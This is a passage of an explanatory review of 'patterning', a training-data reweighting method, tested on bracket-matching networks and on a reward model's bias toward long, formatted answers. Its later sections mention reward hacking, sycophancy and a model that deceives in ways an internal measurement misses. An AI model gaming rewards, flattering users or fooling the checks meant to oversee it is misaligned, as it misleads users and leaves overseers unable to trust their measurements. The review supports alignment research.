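Wang and Murfet wanted to change the outcome by changing the LLC, since the posterior prefers the solution with the lower LLC. They took 30 of Li and colleagues' networks and measured how extra weight on each of 1,024 training strings would change the LLC. They averaged the results separately over the three networks closest to Nested and the three closest to Equal-Count, which gave each string two susceptibilities, one per rule. The method, as used here, therefore needs trained examples of both the wanted and the unwanted solution before it can start.

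To favor Nested, the method aims to lower its LLC and raise that of Equal-Count. If the two rows of χ are perpendicular and equal in length, the pseudo-inverse gives each string a weight change proportional to its susceptibility gap, which is χ for Equal-Count minus χ for Nested. A string with 0.1 for Equal-Count and 0.3 for Nested has a gap of −0.2, so it should get less weight to favor Nested and more to favor Equal-Count. Otherwise, the exact answer includes corrections, and Wang and Murfet treat the gap as a good starting point.

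They then looked at the strings with the largest gaps in each direction and described what they had in common:

- "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Extra weight on them should raise Nested's LLC.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of the string, as in "))()". Extra weight on them should raise Equal-Count's LLC.

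The second description took more judgment. The most extreme strings in that direction were valid and had no obvious common feature, so Wang and Murfet based the description on invalid strings that were nearly as extreme.

From here on, the researchers generated new strings of each kind with handwritten rules instead of using the equation's weights. The new strings replaced randomly chosen invalid strings in a training set of 200,000. The "almost nested" set received two copies each of about 18,000 new strings, and the "almost equal" set received four copies each of 19,000. Both bracket rules reject all of the added strings, so none of the labels indicates which rule is right.

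Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset, and measured LLCs on all three datasets using 15 of the original networks.

| Training set | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| "Almost nested" added | Nested rises | Nested rises, Equal-Count barely changes | 0.004 |
| "Almost equal" added | Equal-Count rises | Both fall, Nested much further | 0.497 |

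The first intervention raised the LLC where it was supposed to, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as planned. This is good evidence that training data can determine which of two algorithms a network learns, even when the algorithms agree on every training example. However, most networks trained on the original data already learned Equal-Count, so the intervention only raised its share from a majority to 100%, and Equal-Count is the cruder of the two rules.

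The push toward Nested was only partly successful. Wang and Murfet had predicted that the added strings would make Equal-Count more complex. Instead, the strings made Nested simpler, which also favored Nested but meant that only one of the theory's two predictions about the LLC was correct. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a linear approximation. They attribute the weaker effect on accuracy to how common the added strings already were. About 3,700 in every 100,000 random strings are "almost equal" and only about 500 are "almost nested", so adding more "almost equal" strings should make less difference.

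The hand-written rules may offer another explanation. In both kinds of string, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by exactly two, so a network that counts should find them about equally hard. But a network that checks nesting can spot the mistake more easily in one kind than in the other. In "(())))" nothing is wrong until the last two brackets, whereas the generating rule for "almost equal" strings makes every one start with a closing bracket, which no valid string can do. This would explain why one kind made Nested harder and the other made it easier, while neither had much effect on Equal-Count. Measuring the susceptibilities of the generated strings would show whether they still had the gap that Wang and Murfet had selected for.

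The same feature makes 0.497 harder to interpret. At least half of all held-out strings should start with a closing bracket, so a network could score around 0.5 by rejecting those and only counting brackets in the rest. Li and colleagues found that only one-layer networks trained without weight decay relied on the first bracket, but their training data did not include tens of thousands of extra strings that reward doing so. Wang and Murfet conclude from the spread of accuracies that more networks had learned Nested. They could confirm this by scoring the networks only on held-out strings that start with an opening bracket.

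## The test on a 9-billion-parameter reward model and the problem of choosing a target

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues moved from toy networks to a problem AI developers face in practice, the tendency of reward models to prefer long, heavily formatted answers.

### Why reward models favor long answers

A reward model is a language model adapted to give answers a numerical score. To train a chatbot, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. If f is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the model gives that choice a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and its loss on the pair is minus the logarithm of this probability. The loss is 0.13 when f is 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal,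 and 2.13 when f is −2.

In public preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56–63% of the time. Reward models learn to use length to predict the choice, and they rely on it far more than this mild imbalance justifies. Chatbots trained against these models then learn to pad their answers.

The benchmark RM-Bench exposes the bias by varying style separately from correctness. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, math and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one in Easy comparisons, matches its style in Normal ones, and is less elaborate in Hard ones. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

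Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on a public dataset called Skywork-Reward-Preference. They dropped 2,504 pairs whose two answers were identical after an overlong prompt was cut off, leaving 74,508. The trained model got 87.6% of Easy comparisons right, 70.6% of Normal ones and 42.4% of Hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. On code it scored 73.0%, 52.2% and 29.1%, so it could barely tell working code from broken code when the styles matched, and mostly went by style when they differed.

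### What the reweighting changed

The first target had three observables, the average losses on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. It was dμ = (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. A model that stops relying on style should do worse on Easy comparisons, where style had been helping it.

The second target had fifteen observables, which were the Easy, Normal and Hard losses in each of five categories. Two of the categories covered safety, one with prompts the model should refuse and the other with harmless prompts it should answer. The goal in every category was to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount and leave the Normal loss unchanged.

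The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark with its own prompts and answers. The "gentler" target, (4, −1, −2), used a lower overall strength α.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three entries | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Three entries, gentler | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
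| Fifteen entries | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three entries, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The overall score fell by 0.4 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4. If the model had stopped using style altogether and still judged content as well as before, accuracy on all three splits would have been near 70.6%, and the overall score would have risen by almost 4 points. Accuracy on Easy fell most of the way to that level, but accuracy on Hard rose only halfway to it.

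The results differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. On chat the bias disappeared, with Easy at 65.5% and Hard at 65.9%. On code almost nothing changed. The fifteen-entry target specified a change twice as large for code as for math, yet accuracy on Hard rose by 2.1 points for code, which is within the noise, and by 22.7 for math. All ten Easy and Hard scores moved in the requested direction. Accuracy isn't the same as loss, so the sizes of the changes need not match the target exactly, but the target was clearly a poor guide to how far each score would move.

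The fifteen-entry target raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. This would be expected if the more detailed target had partly fitted the training weights to RM-Bench. The gentler target seems to offer the best tradeoff of the three. It raised the Hard score by 9.2 points, and its drop on RewardBench 2 was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Tracing a failure to 2,112 training pairs

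The three-entry target lowered accuracy most on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The reward model should score an answer to these prompts above a refusal. On Easy comparisons of this kind, where the helpful answer is also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because every training pair has its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the pairs responsible. They suspected pairs of the same kind, in which a long helpful answer was chosen over a short refusal. A search for phrases such as "I cannot help" found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal. Their average weight was 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Weights were lowest in the 2,112 pairs whose chosen answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. They averaged 0.27, and 27% were negative. The researchers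 handled a negative weight by swapping the pair's labels, so the new model was trained to prefer the refusal in those pairs.

They then reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained. The drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, the gain on Hard was 14.6 points, and the RewardBench 2 score still fell by 1.4 points. Nothing else had changed, so this is good evidence that less than 3% of the data caused about 70% of the drop. Length only partly explains the low weights, since pairs with equally lopsided lengths had an average weight of 0.56 when the rejected response was not a refusal.

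This result followed from the target, which specified a higher loss on Easy comparisons of every kind, and pairs that teach a model to answer harmless questions keep that loss low. With the fifteen-entry target, accuracy on these comparisons fell by only 1.7 points, perhaps because that target also specified that Normal losses in the same category should stay unchanged.

### Simpler and stronger alternatives

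In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduce formatting bias without retraining the reward model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They wrote 500 pairs of answers that differed only in their Markdown, found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to it, and set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Hard rose by an average of 7.3 points. The largest gain on Hard was 10.3 points. That model lost 5.5 points on Easy and gained 1.6 overall, almost exactly the same result as with the fifteen-entry target.

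Wang and colleagues give SteerRM's strongest result on Hard as a gain of 13.2 points. That result used features found with RM-Bench's own answers, which makes it the fairer comparison, since patterning used RM-Bench too. But Sun and colleagues also report larger gains from finding features in one reward model and switching them off in others. One model gained 14.2 points on Hard, the same as with patterning, and its overall score rose by 0.6. Another gained 28.4 points on Hard but lost 6.5 overall. The reward models differ and SteerRM has no RewardBench 2 scores, so neither method has a clear lead in accuracy. SteerRM takes much less computing, but it needs a sparse autoencoder already trained for the base model.

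The two methods may be correcting different things. SteerRM targets formatting. Of the surface features that Wang and colleagues measured, the three-entry patterning weights correlate most strongly with length, measured as how many more words the chosen answer has than the rejected one. That correlation is still weak, at −0.23, and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. Among pairs of similar length, the weights have almost no correlation with formatting.

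Wang and colleagues tested whether a rule based on length alone would do as well, a comparison the induction experiment lacked. The rule lowered a pair's weight in proportion to how much longer the chosen answer was than the rejected one, but left pairs with extreme differences at a weight of 1. In a single run, it raised Hard by 30.0 points and lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. In the matching run, patterning raised Hard by 12.2 points and lowered Easy by 13.6 and RewardBench 2 by 1.5.

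However, the researchers used a sweep to choose patterning's strength but did not tune the length rule, which was far too strong. They acknowledge that a different strength might do better. If the length rule's effects shrank in proportion to its strength, two-fifths of the strength would give about +12 on Hard, −17 on Easy and −4 on RewardBench 2. Patterning would still be ahead, but by much less.

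Better data beats all of these by a wide margin. The makers of the Skywork dataset later used human and machine labor to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the selection scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Even their 1-billion-parameter model gets 57.8% on Hard, slightly more than the 9-billion-parameter patterned model. These models had about 350 times as many training pairs and some had different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method makes better use of a given dataset. But it shows that a developer with enough good data doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on either Easy or Hard to improve the other.

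Wang and colleagues respond that preference data is expensive, that human intuition limits how finely people can shape a model by choosing data, and that a developer could also reweight a curated dataset, which they have not tested. The dataset they used offers some evidence that susceptibilities can help identify useful data. It includes 8,304 pairs that another team had built to counter style bias. In every category except code, the measurements indicated that extra weight on these pairs would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, though the calculation did not use any information about where the pairs came from. The fifteen-entry target gave them more weight than average. It also reduced the weight of 22,624 pairs that looked reasonable, because they helped on Easy more than on Hard.

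Curation also leaves biases that nobody thought to look for. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes an automated search that proposes and tests possible biases. The search found that an 8-billion-parameter model from the heavily curated series still often favors redundant spacing and made-up content. Patterning would not have discovered these biases either, because it needs an observable before it can start, but such a search could supply one.

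### Using the same weights on other models

Without any new measurements, the three-entry weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also raised accuracy on Hard for two other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on Easy fell by 17.7 and 16.0 points respectively, and on RewardBench 2 by 3.2 and 2.2. SteerRM raised accuracy on Hard by only 5.7 points for a reward model of the same size and family as the smaller one, but it lowered accuracy on Easy by only 4.3. On Llama 3.1 8B, the weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B raised accuracy on Hard by just 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

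Training settings differed between the models, but the learning rate is unlikely to explain the weak result on Llama. Llama's rate was five times the original model's, and the small Gemma's was four times.

Wang and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that the weights capture something about the data itself. The result on Llama suggests that this is only partly true. To the extent that the weights do capture a property of the data, a method that never samples a posterior might also detect it. The study does not compare its weights with ones from an ordinary influence function aimed at the same target, so it cannot show that singular learning theory was needed to find them.

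### How much the test shows

The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to score the result. RewardBench 2 is independent of the training data and of the observables, but they consulted it when choosing targets and strengths, so it is a validation set rather than a true held-out test. They also picked the main target from a sweep over several candidates. Retraining with the chosen weights gave consistent results across the five seeds, but that doesn't show how well a target would work if someone had to choose it without trying it first.

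The retraining also departed from the equation by swapping the labels on pairs with negative weights. These made up 5.3% of pairs for the three-entry target and 18.1%, or about 13,500, for the fifteen-entry target. Swapping is safer than training on a negative weight because the push toward the other answer fades once the model scores it higher. But if the model starts with a gap of 2 in favor of the chosen answer, the swapped pair pushes e², or about 7.4 times, as hard as the equation specifies. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a principled treatment.

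The changes were far too large for the linear theory to guarantee anything. At the strength used, the formula predicts that the Hard loss will fall by about 2. But loss can't go below zero, and a model that scored every pair of answers equally would have a loss of only 0.69.

It is also unclear what the test changed inside the model. Wang and Murfet had said that data curation targets a model's input-output behavior, while patterning targets its internal structure. But the benchmark losses used in September measure input-output behavior. Wang and colleagues reply that a loss averaged over the local posterior reflects how the model computes its score. That follows if structural Bayesianism is right, but they report no measurement of the retrained models' internals. One check would be to find the formatting features that SteerRM switches off and see whether they still affect the patterned model's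 scores.

### Goals without a benchmark

Style bias is unusually easy to specify, since someone can rewrite an answer in three styles without changing its content. It may also be unusually easy to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) sort the biases of reward models by how well a simple correction works on them. The correction finds a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks the bias and removes it. It works on biases toward length, expressions of uncertainty and an answer's position, but not on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Success in removing length bias is therefore weak evidence that a method would also remove sycophancy. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers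 wanted, to be harder to separate from real quality. For sycophancy, they suggest contrasting more and less sycophantic datasets.

There is no agreed target for honesty or the absence of power-seeking. Wang and Murfet propose writing such goals as constraints on how a model responds to data. Their example for honesty is that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". For robustness, a model's computations should not differ much between two specified kinds of input. If power-seeking turns out to have a recognizable internal structure, a target could exclude that structure. They also suggest studying models that have gone wrong and turning any internal signs those models share into further constraints.

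Another of their proposals builds on the bracket experiment. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually, but not always, in a corner. "Go to the corner" may be simpler than "go to the cheese", and the posterior may favor it even though it earns less reward. Training data that makes the corner rule more complex could shift the posterior toward the cheese rule. Wang and Murfet stress that all these applications are "prospective" and that nobody has established the chain from susceptibilities to safety.

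The honesty constraint shows how hard it is to write a good target. A model with no component that responds to deception might never deceive anyone, but it might also be unable to warn a user about a scam. The target would have to distinguish recognizing deception from practicing it, and somebody would need examples that make the same distinction. Wang and Murfet accept that specifying a target is difficult and argue only that it may be easier than specifying good behavior through training data alone.

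Developers could also correct a target as they discover its failures, and Wang and colleagues present the move from three entries to fifteen as a simple example. That correction depended on RM-Bench including 157 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4 points whether or not the researchers had reset the 2,112 weights, so it did not reveal the problem. A bad target for honesty could do similar damage that no benchmark measures. Resolution expresses the hope that scalable oversight will eventually determine what the "settings" of SLT's "knobs" should be, which leaves specification to a field that is itself unfinished.

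### Objections from outside

Few people outside the group that developed patterning seem to have published criticism of it. Outsiders have mostly argued about SLT, and the reward-model test does not rely on the free-energy formula that Vaintrob disputes. Two more general arguments are relevant to patterning, although neither was originally a criticism of it.

One argument is that curation makes patterning unnecessary. Anyone who can build a benchmark for a bias can usually also build training pairs against it, and people can read those pairs before training on them. The argument is strong for style bias, given the curated models' scores. It is weaker where people can recognize a fault but don't know which training data causes it. The 2,112 refusal pairs show that training weights can help find such data, though in that case the reweighting had created the fault.

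The other is that training on measurements of a model's internals is dangerous. Suppose developers adjust the data until no component appears to respond to deception. The model may be honest, or it may deceive in a way the measurement misses. The developers can no longer rely on the measurement to distinguish these cases, because they used it as a target. Patterning is less exposed to this problem than methods that put such a measurement directly into the loss, because gradient descent runs only on reweighted data and does not directly reward fooling the measurement. Pressure to fool the measurement comes instead from the person who tries several targets and keeps the one that scores best. This pressure would grow if developers measured and adjusted repeatedly during training, as Wang and Murfet plan to do. The obvious precaution is to keep some measurements out of both the target and the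 tuning, which the September test did not do with either of its benchmarks.
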